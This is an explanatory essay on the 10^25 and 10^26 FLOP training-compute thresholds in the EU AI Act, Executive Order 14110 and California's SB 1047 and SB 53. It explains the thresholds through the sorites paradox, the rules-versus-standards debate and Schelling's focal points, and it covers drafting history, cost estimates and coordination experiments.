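# The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds in AI law as artificial focal points

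## Training compute, vague boundaries and focal points

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer owes extra legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26, as have California's bills on the most capable models. Researchers know of no change inside a model at either amount that would make it the right place for a threshold. The numbers are round, public and easy to remember, which partly explains whatever force they have.

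### Training compute

The AI models these laws cover are very large collections of numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by running data through it, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic involved, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

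Total training compute is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip used in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy roughly a thousand A100s for a year. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

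Regulators care about the number of arithmetic steps used in training because of scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and loss, which is the amount of error in a model's predictions. As developers increase compute, together with parameters and data, loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability at practical tasks, though much less smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore describe the links from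 compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk as imperfect, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. It is good enough to justify closer attention to larger training runs, but not to determine the size at which that attention should begin.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at the European threshold and $70 million at the American one, using an optimistic 2024 rental price and excluding staff and experiments. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 into the early 2020s. At that pace, the gap between the two thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth.

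### One more operation

Suppose a regulator is satisfied that a training run of exactly 10^25 operations needs no special scrutiny. One more operation cannot turn a harmless model into a worrying one, so a run of 10^25 + 1 operations needs no scrutiny either. Repeating this step eventually exempts a run of 10^26 operations, then 10^30, then a run of any size. The argument also works in reverse. If everyone wants a very large run inspected, and removing one operation never changes whether a run needs inspection, then even the run that trains a student's spam filter needs it.

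This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites series. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

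Training compute meets the sorites requirement of slight differences between neighbouring cases about as well as any quantity could. The requirement of clear cases at both ends is met for anyone who grants that tiny models are harmless and that some conceivable giant model would need oversight. (Someone who thinks no model ever needs oversight avoids the puzzle, but has no use for a threshold either.) Compute does not meet the requirement that the dimension alone settle the matter, because whether a model is dangerous also depends on its data and training methods. A strict sorites series therefore has to hold those fixed and imagine a single recipe scaled up step by step. The real boundary is blurred both because "needs scrutiny" is a vague phrase and because compute is only a proxy for the things that would justify scrutiny.

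Any real dispute over the threshold would involve more than a single operation. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can fairly object that its model will hardly differ from one trained with 10^25. If the legislature raises the threshold by 10% in response, the next developer can make the same objection, and twenty-five successive increases of 10% would take the threshold past 10^26. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that such slides are dangerous because each concession changes people's willingness or ability to resist later ones.

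Small and large training runs differ even without a definite line between them. The LibreTexts textbook page *Drawing the Line* uses the term "line-drawing fallacy" for inferring "there is no difference between X and Y" from "there is no definite line between X and Y". For example, some shades fall unclearly between red and orange, but many things are clearly red.

Philosophers disagree about where the sorites argument goes wrong. According to the epistemic theory, vague words have sharp boundaries, but nobody can discover where they are. On that view, there is an exact amount of compute at which scrutiny becomes warranted, and any number in a statute is a guess at it. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many equally acceptable ways, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. On their view, a legislature that writes 10^25 has picked one of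 many acceptable boundaries. Neither theory gives the person drafting the law a way to show that 10^25 is correct and 1.3 × 10^25 is not.

A drafter would have a reason to choose a particular threshold if models' risk profiles changed at that amount of compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether such an inflection point exists. Heim and Koessler, who disagree with Hooker about the value of thresholds, do not identify one either. They write that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain, so a low threshold may catch harmless models and a high one may miss dangerous ones.

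Replacing the line with a grey zone, say with lighter duties between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and full duties above, does not help either. A grey zone has two edges, and the one-more-operation argument applies at both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, using the example of twilight, which falls between day and night but has no clear start.

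### Rules and standards

A law still needs a cut-off, because a duty to notify a regulator either binds a developer or does not, and a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know which before it starts. Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that legal actors often fix such cut-offs with little or none of the information they would need to place them well. One example is recklessness, where the law separates the degree that makes a killing manslaughter from the degree that makes it murder. Compute cut-offs also go out of date. LawAI accepts that setting some threshold is necessary and that any threshold will become obsolete.

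The cut-off does not have to be a number. Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a bright-line rule, because one easily checked fact decides the case. A requirement to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, and applying it takes a judgement about the weather, the traffic and the road. For AI, a standard might cover any model capable of causing serious harm. A developer could not be sure that its model fell under such a law until it had tested the model, and two competent experts might interpret the same test results differently. A compute threshold is a bright-line rule, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from the model's planned size and the amount of data.

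Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, finds that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply afterwards. He adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply work out how it applies to something they are planning. This favours a numerical threshold for compute. But rules are expensive to create largely because somebody has to work out beforehand where the line belongs, and nobody knows enough to do that properly for compute. A legislature can still write a rule, but it has to base the exact figure on something other than evidence about harm.

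Rules also misclassify some cases. A speed limit can forbid driving at 66 on an empty road in good light but allow 60 in fog. Similarly, a compute threshold can cover a large but unremarkable model and miss a small, dangerous one. Heim and Koessler think this is tolerable if crossing the threshold mainly triggers closer scrutiny. They propose using compute as a first filter, then testing what a model can do to determine which safety measures it needs. They cite a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. This defence becomes weaker as more of a law's requirements depend on crossing the threshold alone.

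### Focal points, natural and artificial

If evidence about harm cannot determine the exact figure, people can still settle on one because it is conspicuous. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how this works with a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. Neither can just go to a favourite spot or guess where the other would go, because the other is guessing too. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other also finds it obvious. Such a place is a focal point, often called a Schelling point, and its central condition is that each person expects the others to expect it. The place does not have to be a good one, and may be a long walk for both of them.

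The store can also create a focal point. In one of Schelling's variations, the management puts up a conspicuous sign suggesting that people who become separated meet at the information booth. Even if nothing made the booth an obvious meeting place before, the sign solves the couple's problem, provided each can count on the other having seen it.

The same contrast appears when people must agree on a boundary. Some boundaries are conspicuous because something changes there. An army that has retreated to a river can be expected to make a stand on the bank, whereas stopping in open fields a mile further on would look like a pause in the retreat. "None at all" is also a natural boundary. Schelling observes that during the Second World War, "no gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and under what circumstances. A ban on all training would be a similar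 boundary for AI, but a legislature that wants most AI development to go ahead cannot adopt one.

Other boundaries are artificial focal lines, conspicuous only because of how people write or announce them. Parallels of latitude are one example. Midnight is another, since nothing about tiredness or the next day's work changes at twelve. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night and intending to stop at midnight. Ten more minutes never means losing much sleep, so a player choosing between 12:00 and 12:10 always prefers the later time. The player will stop at midnight only by treating it as the one credible stopping place, with playing until dawn as the alternative.

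Like midnight, 10^25 stands out because of a convention. It looks round because people count in tens and because the unit is the single operation. In powers of two it is slightly more than 2^83. Researchers sometimes measure training in petaFLOP/s-days, where one unit is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day. In that unit the European threshold is about 115,700, a number that few people would remember and a legislature would be unlikely to choose. But lawyers, engineers and officials in every country use decimal notation, so they can all see that 10^25 is round. Because 10^24 and 10^26 are just as round, roundness only narrows the continuum to a handful of candidates, and some other factor must explain the choice among them.

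Unlike the department store, a statute binds people whether or not they find its number memorable. A conspicuous number still helps with two things the legal text cannot secure by itself. It helps developers and officials keep the same figure in mind, and it helps the legislature refuse requests to move the line by a tenth. The drawback is that a developer who wants to finish just under the line can also see it. It is therefore an open question whether the conspicuousness of 10^25 and 10^26 makes the law easier to enforce or easier to game. It is also unclear how long either number can keep its meaning as better training methods let later models match earlier ones with less compute.

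## How 10^25 and 10^26 were written into law

The number 10^26 entered American policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Five weeks later, 10^25 appeared in a draft of the EU AI Act. California's legislators used 10^26 in a 2024 bill and a 2025 law. The texts reveal little about why the drafters chose these numbers, and most accounts of the reasons are inferences from which models each number covered at the time.

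### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks, and "dual-use" refers to dangerous uses alongside ordinary ones. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Companies did not need a licence, and the section did not forbid any training run.

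The order left the exact scope of these duties to the Secretary, who was to define technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, interim figures applied:

- For models in general, the duty began above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that also takes in arithmetic on whole numbers.
- For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, it began above 10^23.
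- For hardware, owners had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster figure is a speed, so it can only be compared with 10^26 over a length of time. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster completes 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At 40% of its rated speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, it takes about a month. A cluster just large enough to trigger a report could therefore complete a reportable training run within weeks. This fit suggests that somebody checked the two figures against each other, although the order includes no such calculation.

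The order uses 10^26 again in a passage on American cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring these companies to report foreign training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. A run would meet this test if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the size described above. Like the earlier figure, this test was to last only until the Secretary made her own determination.

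The biological figure is a thousand times lower than the general one, and the order does not explain the gap. One plausible reason, given in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is that specialised models can be dangerous even when small. When researchers turned MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, towards finding toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all, because researchers have not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools and data quality matters much more there. By July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model had passed the lower threshold on an outside estimate, while no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

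The order gives no reason for 10^26 either, but some of the advice the White House received suggests one. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, told the White House science office that the next generation of models warranted regulation, particularly those trained with substantially more compute than any model to date. Other proposals followed the same logic, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites some that would have set the first threshold at 10^26 or 10^27. This doesn't prove that the order's drafters reasoned the same way.

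Anyone setting a compute threshold in 2023 had to consider GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The 10^26 threshold was roughly five times that, and no known model had reached it. Heim and Koessler conclude that the order's thresholds "are designed to capture future models". This is a sensible inference from where the threshold was set, but it is not based on any statement from the people who set it.

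A drafter who wanted a line above GPT-4 could have written 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25. Going up to the next power of ten, 10^26, produced a round number and left a margin in case the estimate of GPT-4's compute was too low. At the fourfold yearly growth of the preceding decade, that fivefold gap would close in only about fourteen months.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. The revocation eliminated the order's 10^26 reporting threshold without replacing it.

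### The European negotiations

The European Union negotiated its threshold. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, had each adopted a version of the AI Act, and they settled their differences in closed meetings with the European Commission, known as trilogues. Gulf News carried a report citing people familiar with the talks, who described a preliminary plan to address concerns about models such as GPT-4 without regulating new startups too heavily. A training-compute threshold suited that purpose because few startups could afford a very large training run.

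Google (2023) opposed the idea in an October lobbying paper, calling compute, training data and user numbers unsuitable as criteria. It wanted binding rules only for general-purpose AI used in high-risk applications. A few days before the final trilogue, France, Germany and Italy also did not support the approach proposed by Spain, which then held the Council presidency, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

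Spain's draft of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the European threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same number as in the order Biden had signed four weeks earlier. Above it, the law would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law would also presume that a model had a significant impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union had access to it. The covering note describes both tests to the member states' ambassadors but gives no reason for either number. The draft also left it unclear whether a model had to meet one test or both.

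The threshold had fallen to 10^25 by 6 December, the date on the file of the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The proposal dropped the business-user test from the article, made meeting any one of the remaining criteria enough, and inserted the word "cumulative" before "amount of compute". The editing looks hurried, because the criterion that lets officials designate a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)" had itself become point (b) after the deletion, so it referred to itself. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), published the next day, relayed a press report that the number of business users would remain in an annex as one of the criteria for designating models case by case.

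Neither draft explains the change from 10^26 to 10^25. By the estimates of the time, no existing model would have met the 10^26 threshold, so lowering it to 10^25 brought GPT-4 under the presumption. At about the same time, the negotiators gave up an automatic test based on users, which could have covered popular models of any size. This looks like a trade, though that is only an inference from two drafts eight days apart.

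The European Commission justified the 10^25 threshold soon after the political deal, in its question-and-answer page of 11 December, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said the threshold captures the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It added that nobody yet understands the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough and that such models could pose systemic risks, so it is reasonable to give their developers extra duties. It called compute "a first proxy" for capability.

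The connection with GPT-4 is documented for the European number but only inferred for the American one. Even so, the Commission gave its explanation after the Parliament and Council had agreed on the number, and that explanation would have supported several other numbers equally well. A threshold of 1.5 × 10^25, for example, would also have captured GPT-4, on the usual estimate of its training compute. But 10^25 is the nearest power of ten below that estimate, and 10^26 is the nearest above it. The most likely explanation for the two numbers is that each set of drafters decided whether GPT-4 should fall above or below the threshold, then rounded to a power of ten.

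The Commission's most relevant technical work on this part of the law also seems to have come later. According to the editors' note to Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had supported the legislative process since 2020. But it began its internal study of the technical questions in the chapter on general-purpose models, including compute, only after the agreement of December 2023. Negotiators may well have had other technical advice before then.

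Observers immediately disagreed about the 10^25 threshold. In a statement on 9 December, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. A report carried by Fortune (2023) the same day cited experts who thought GPT-4 was the only one. The report also gave the threshold as 10^25 operations per second, mistaking a total for a speed. A computer that fast would need about 32 billion of the A100 chips described earlier, so read literally, the threshold would have covered no existing model.

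### The adopted text of Article 51

The European Parliament and Council adopted the EU AI Act in June 2024. It entered into force that August, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 51, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, is greater than 10^25.

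A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and any model with such capabilities counts as a systemic-risk model. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The threshold therefore serves as evidence that a model is among the most capable in existence. Developers can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic-risk models.

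The European Commission's *Recital 111* reproduces the passage explaining the article. The passage treats compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", but it does not derive the figure from any measurement. Heim and Koessler quote its explanation of "cumulative", which includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) when these are meant to improve the model before release.

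Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, Heim and Koessler read it as aimed at whichever models are at or beyond the frontier at a given time. The European Commission has since taken the same view, writing in a set of answers that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". In 2026 the Commission still gave the figure as 10^25 on a page about developers' duties, and noted that it was under review.

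### What the two numbers cost in 2024

Heim and Koessler's estimates of about $7 million and $70 million match an earlier step-by-step calculation by Jack Clark in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, from March 2024. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a developer that such laws affect. He assumed that a company rented Nvidia H100 chips, then the newest generation, at a bulk price of $2 per chip per hour and trained with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that lets the chips work faster.

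Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 in this format. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips half of the calculations and is of little use in training, so Clark halved it and rounded to 2,000 trillion. He then assumed that the chips would do useful work at 40% of that speed. For 10^26 operations the calculation is:

- 2,000 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second
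- 8 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour
- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = about 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2 = about $69.4 million

A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost about $6.9 million, a tenth of the figures for 10^26. With 10,000 chips, the 10^25 run would take about two weeks and the 10^26 run nearly five months.

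Clark then multiplied both results by 1.5 to allow for bugs, hardware faults and other failures, giving about $10.4 million and $104 million. These estimates depend heavily on his assumptions. When he repeated the larger calculation for the older A100 chip, with 16-bit numbers, 60% efficiency and a price of $0.80 an hour, he got $119 million before any allowance for failures. All of the estimates use chip rental prices from early 2024.

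Clark predicted from these calculations that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had anticipated. Very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, he wrote, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French developer Mistral was among them. In December 2023, however, experts could name only a few models above 10^25. Four months after Clark wrote, Heim and Koessler counted only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing the threshold, Inflection-2. They also counted several that had crossed it according to outside estimates, and perhaps a handful more. The number of models was still small, but it was no longer just GPT-4 and Gemini, and many firms could afford to train one.

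### California's two bills

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the legislature passed applied to "covered models", which had to be trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill would have required developers of these models to adopt safety protocols and to be able to shut the models down.

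By Clark's figures, the cost test was harder to meet than the compute test. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million paid for about 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have exceeded the compute threshold but not been covered by the law. The cost test would therefore have made 10^26 only a minimum, and the effective threshold would have risen as chips became cheaper, since halving the rental price doubles the compute that $100 million buys.

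SB 1047 set a lower threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would have counted only as a derivative of the original. The operations threshold was harder to reach than the cost threshold, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Clark's price. The figure is less round than the others, and the definition gives no reason for setting it at three-tenths of the main threshold.

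Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that such a law could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 replaces the cost test with a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

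Every frontier developer must publish certain information when it releases a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because these heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue rather than the price of a training run, a new company with rich investors and few customers could spend a billion dollars on a model and still avoid them until its revenue reached the threshold.

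California's drafters most likely took 10^26 from Biden's order, since the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" matches the order's wording and neither California definition came with a derivation of the number. The order's choice of 10^26 is usually explained by the fact that it was more computation than any known model had used in 2023. That reasoning no longer applied when the number became law in California in 2025, because existing models had already passed it. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released that February, used several times 10^26 operations.

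The thresholds also have different legal effects in the four instruments. In Biden's order, 10^26 was a temporary threshold, to be used until an official wrote the criteria. In the AI Act, exceeding 10^25 creates a presumption. In SB 53, a model above 10^26 is a frontier model by definition, regardless of its capabilities.

| Instrument | Number | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Interim trigger for reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
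| AI Act, Article 51(2) (EU, 2024) | 10^25 floating-point operations | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which brings systemic-risk duties | Applies since August 2025; number under review in 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26 operations and over $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | Would have defined the models subject to safety duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
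| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 operations; developer revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Defines frontier models and the developers that owe transparency and incident reports | Took effect January 2026 |

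## Why a round number can hold as a stopping point

A legislature that cannot point to evidence of harm at exactly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP needs another reason to refuse a developer who asks for a slightly higher threshold. Schelling's theory of bargaining suggests one by explaining how a boundary with little justification can still hold, though compute thresholds only partly meet the conditions for this.

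### Stopping places in a negotiation

Schelling extends the argument from the couple in the department store, who could not talk to each other, to people who can. Two negotiators usually have a range of outcomes that both prefer to no deal. Anywhere in that range, either side could hold out for a bit more, and each knows that the other would rather give way than lose the deal. They stop at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. That expectation depends on what each thinks the other expects, so the merits of the case may not determine where they stop.

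Schelling proposed that expectations converge on outcomes that differ in kind from their neighbours because they are simple, unique or familiar from an earlier deal. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and hold there, but after a fall to 49% the other side will assume that further retreat will follow. The extra percentage point is a trivial loss, but a negotiator at 50% can ask "If not here, where?", while one at 49% has no good answer to a request for 48%.

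Round numbers often serve as stopping points. Schelling remarks that a car salesman who works out a "rock-bottom" price of $2,507.63 is practically begging the customer to knock off the $7.63. When governments shared out the costs of UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. The United States also preferred this formula, and Schelling thinks that may strengthen the example, since a powerful party gets its way more easily when its preferred number is also the obvious one.

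Schelling's appendix on nuclear weapons, however, counts against compute thresholds. Schelling argues there that limits in war have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". Enemies can both recognise a limit of no nuclear weapons, as they can with poison gas. They could hardly settle on a maximum size, because nuclear weapons come in a nearly continuous range of sizes and none stands out. Training runs also come in every size, so by this argument the only stable limit on large runs would be a ban on all training.

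The objection has less force against a statute than against a limit in war, because a legislature publishes its figure, whereas the enemies Schelling describes find their limits by manoeuvre and have to guess what the other side will respect. A power of ten is also similar to a line of latitude, which Schelling accepts can serve as a limit when the landscape contains nothing better. He cites the 38th parallel as a powerful focus for stalemate in the Korean War.

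### Experiments on matching answers

Schelling tried these ideas on what he called an unscientific sample of about forty people. When he asked them to call heads or tails and match a partner's call, 36 chose heads and six chose tails. In another test, two people each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than that. In that test, 36 of 40 people claimed $50.

A third puzzle is the closest to choosing a compute threshold. Schelling asked people to name any amount of money, which they would win if they all named the same one. Of 41 people, 38 wrote a power of ten, but only 12 chose the most popular answer, $1,000,000. Roundness narrowed the unlimited options to a short list, but people were still divided over which amount to pick. Anyone looking for a conspicuous compute threshold has the same difficulty choosing between 10^25 and 10^26. Two of the three exceptions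 were $64 and $64,000, which were familiar quiz-show prizes at the time, so an amount that is not a power of ten can evidently attract people too if they have all heard of it.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated what comes to people's minds from what they expect others to say. McAdams (2000) describes the design in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*. The researchers asked 88 people to name a flower, with no reward for any particular answer, and 35.2% said "rose". Another 90 people knew they would earn more by matching an anonymous partner, and 66.7% of them said "rose". The chance that two random people would both say "rose" was about 12% in the first group and about 44% in the second. Many people in the second group who first thought of a tulip or a daisy must have said "rose" instead because they expected others to say it. The second group matched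 significantly more often on 19 of the 20 questions.

In these flower and coin tests, both players gained equally from a match, whichever answer they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) compared such games with ones in which the two players gained slightly different amounts. In one version, people chose between Chicago skyscrapers while imagining that they were playing with a University of Chicago student. Players often coordinated on the conspicuous option when the payoffs were equal, but if the payoffs differed even minutely, conspicuous labels lost much of their effect and players frequently failed to match.

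Larger rewards do not seem to help people coordinate when payoffs are asymmetric. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people coordinate on the conspicuous option more often when payoffs were symmetric. It made no difference in asymmetric games, where coordination stayed close to the rate that game theory predicts when each player randomises independently.

An example from McAdams shows what the players lose by this. Two people want to meet and each has a favourite place. A player gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for missing each other. Without a shared cue, the equilibrium is for each to go to their own favourite with probability 2/3:

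- They meet at one place or the other with probability (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9.
- Each player's average payoff is (2/9 × 2) + (2/9 × 1) = 2/3.

Both players would do better by agreeing on either place than by failing to agree, since even the less lucky one would get 1. A cue that both followed would therefore help the player it disadvantaged too. The experiments by Crawford and colleagues suggest that people do not reliably follow such cues once their interests diverge even slightly, and the interests of governments and AI companies diverge much more.

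### The law as an announcement

Publicly announcing which option to choose gives people a stronger cue than a conspicuous label does. McAdams argues that laws work partly in this way, by changing what people expect others to do. If the government of a country with no traffic rules announced that everyone should drive on the left, drivers who heard the announcement would expect others to keep left and would do the same to avoid a crash. They would do so even if everyone knew that the government would never punish anyone for driving on the right.

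Any third party could make such an announcement, but McAdams thinks governments have some advantages. People hear about laws through the press and official publicity, and they have a reason to find out what a law requires because breaking it may carry a penalty. A law also stands out from the many private recommendations on the same subject. When people follow officials' announcements, those officials gain a reputation for being followed, which makes their next announcement more effective. McAdams does not claim that any of this matters more than sanctions, and he accepts that the public is often ignorant of the law. Ignorance should be less of a problem for compute thresholds, which concern a small number of companies with lawyers.

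McAdams cites an experiment in which two players with aligned interests tried to choose the same one of three equally good answers. A suggestion from the experimenters raised the rate of matching from 40% to 98%. Legal disputes are harder because somebody loses. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, therefore used a game of conflict, usually called Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Each player chooses to insist or to give way. If both give way, each earns $1. If one insists and the other gives way, the first earns $2 and the second nothing. If both insist, each loses $1. Both want to avoid that last outcome, but each wants the other to give way.

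Eight of the 103 students acted as "leaders", and the rest played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. In some sessions, a message before each round recommended that one player insist and the other give way. The researchers told the players they could ignore it.

| Source of the message | Share of choices matching the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| A spinner, visibly random | 65% |
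| A student picked at random as leader | 74% |
| A student who became leader by scoring well on a quiz | 76% |

In the sessions without a message, 51% of choices happened to match what the message would have been. A spinner that had no authority and gave no reasons added 14 percentage points. The quiz-winning leader did significantly better than the spinner, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the two kinds of leader. Within an hour, players could also be blamed for ignoring an arbitrary signal. Afterwards, they rated an opponent's choice as fairer when it followed the recommendation (5.30 on average on a seven-point scale) than when it did not (4.54).

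These results are more encouraging for round-number laws than those of Crawford and colleagues, possibly because the experiments were designed differently. The Hawk/Dove players received an explicit message about what each should do, and a clash cost them money. Still, about a quarter of choices went against even the most effective leader. This was also a laboratory game played for a few dollars, with only two sessions for each kind of message. Nadler (2017) stressed that law seldom influences people apart from their social setting, and that group identity affects their motives to comply. A company surrounded by lawyers, investors and competitors is in a very different setting from undergraduates in a laboratory.

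### Whose coordination problem a threshold solves

A legislature can use a compute threshold to match its rules to those of other legislatures, to help companies and regulators agree on who owes a duty, or to resist pressure to relax the rules gradually. A focal point helps with each of these in a different way, and roundness matters much more for some than for others.

Legislatures all gain something from sharing a threshold, because a developer usually offers the same model in many countries. If each legislature picked its own figure, developers would have to track several lists of regulated models, and regulators would find it harder to use each other's work. But legislatures disagree about where the threshold should be, like two people who want to meet but favour different places. A government worried about missing a dangerous model will prefer a low threshold, while one worried about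 burdening its own industry will prefer a high one.

Governments have so far converged only partly, on two prominent thresholds a factor of ten apart. McAdams's discussion of measurement standards may explain why neither has displaced the other. When several systems already have many supporters, one more endorsement changes little unless its source stands out. The European Union and the United States are both prominent sources, and a legislator elsewhere can point to either. Legislators can also read each other's bills and talk, so they don't need a focal point the way Schelling's separated couple did. A round number mainly gives them an easy proposal to agree on.

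**Regulators and willing companies.** A developer that intends to obey the law only wants to know whether it applies. If the developer and the regulator disagree about when the duty began, the developer may miss a deadline and the regulator may waste months on a mistake. Both gain from reaching the same answer, so this is close to a pure coordination game, and the published threshold works like the sign in the department store.

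Roundness matters least here. A threshold of 1.3 × 10^25 would settle the question just as well, because the developer's lawyers would look it up. A power of ten is easier to repeat correctly, but people can still get the unit wrong, as in the news report that mistook the European threshold for a speed. Developers and regulators are also more likely to disagree about which operations count than about the number in the law.

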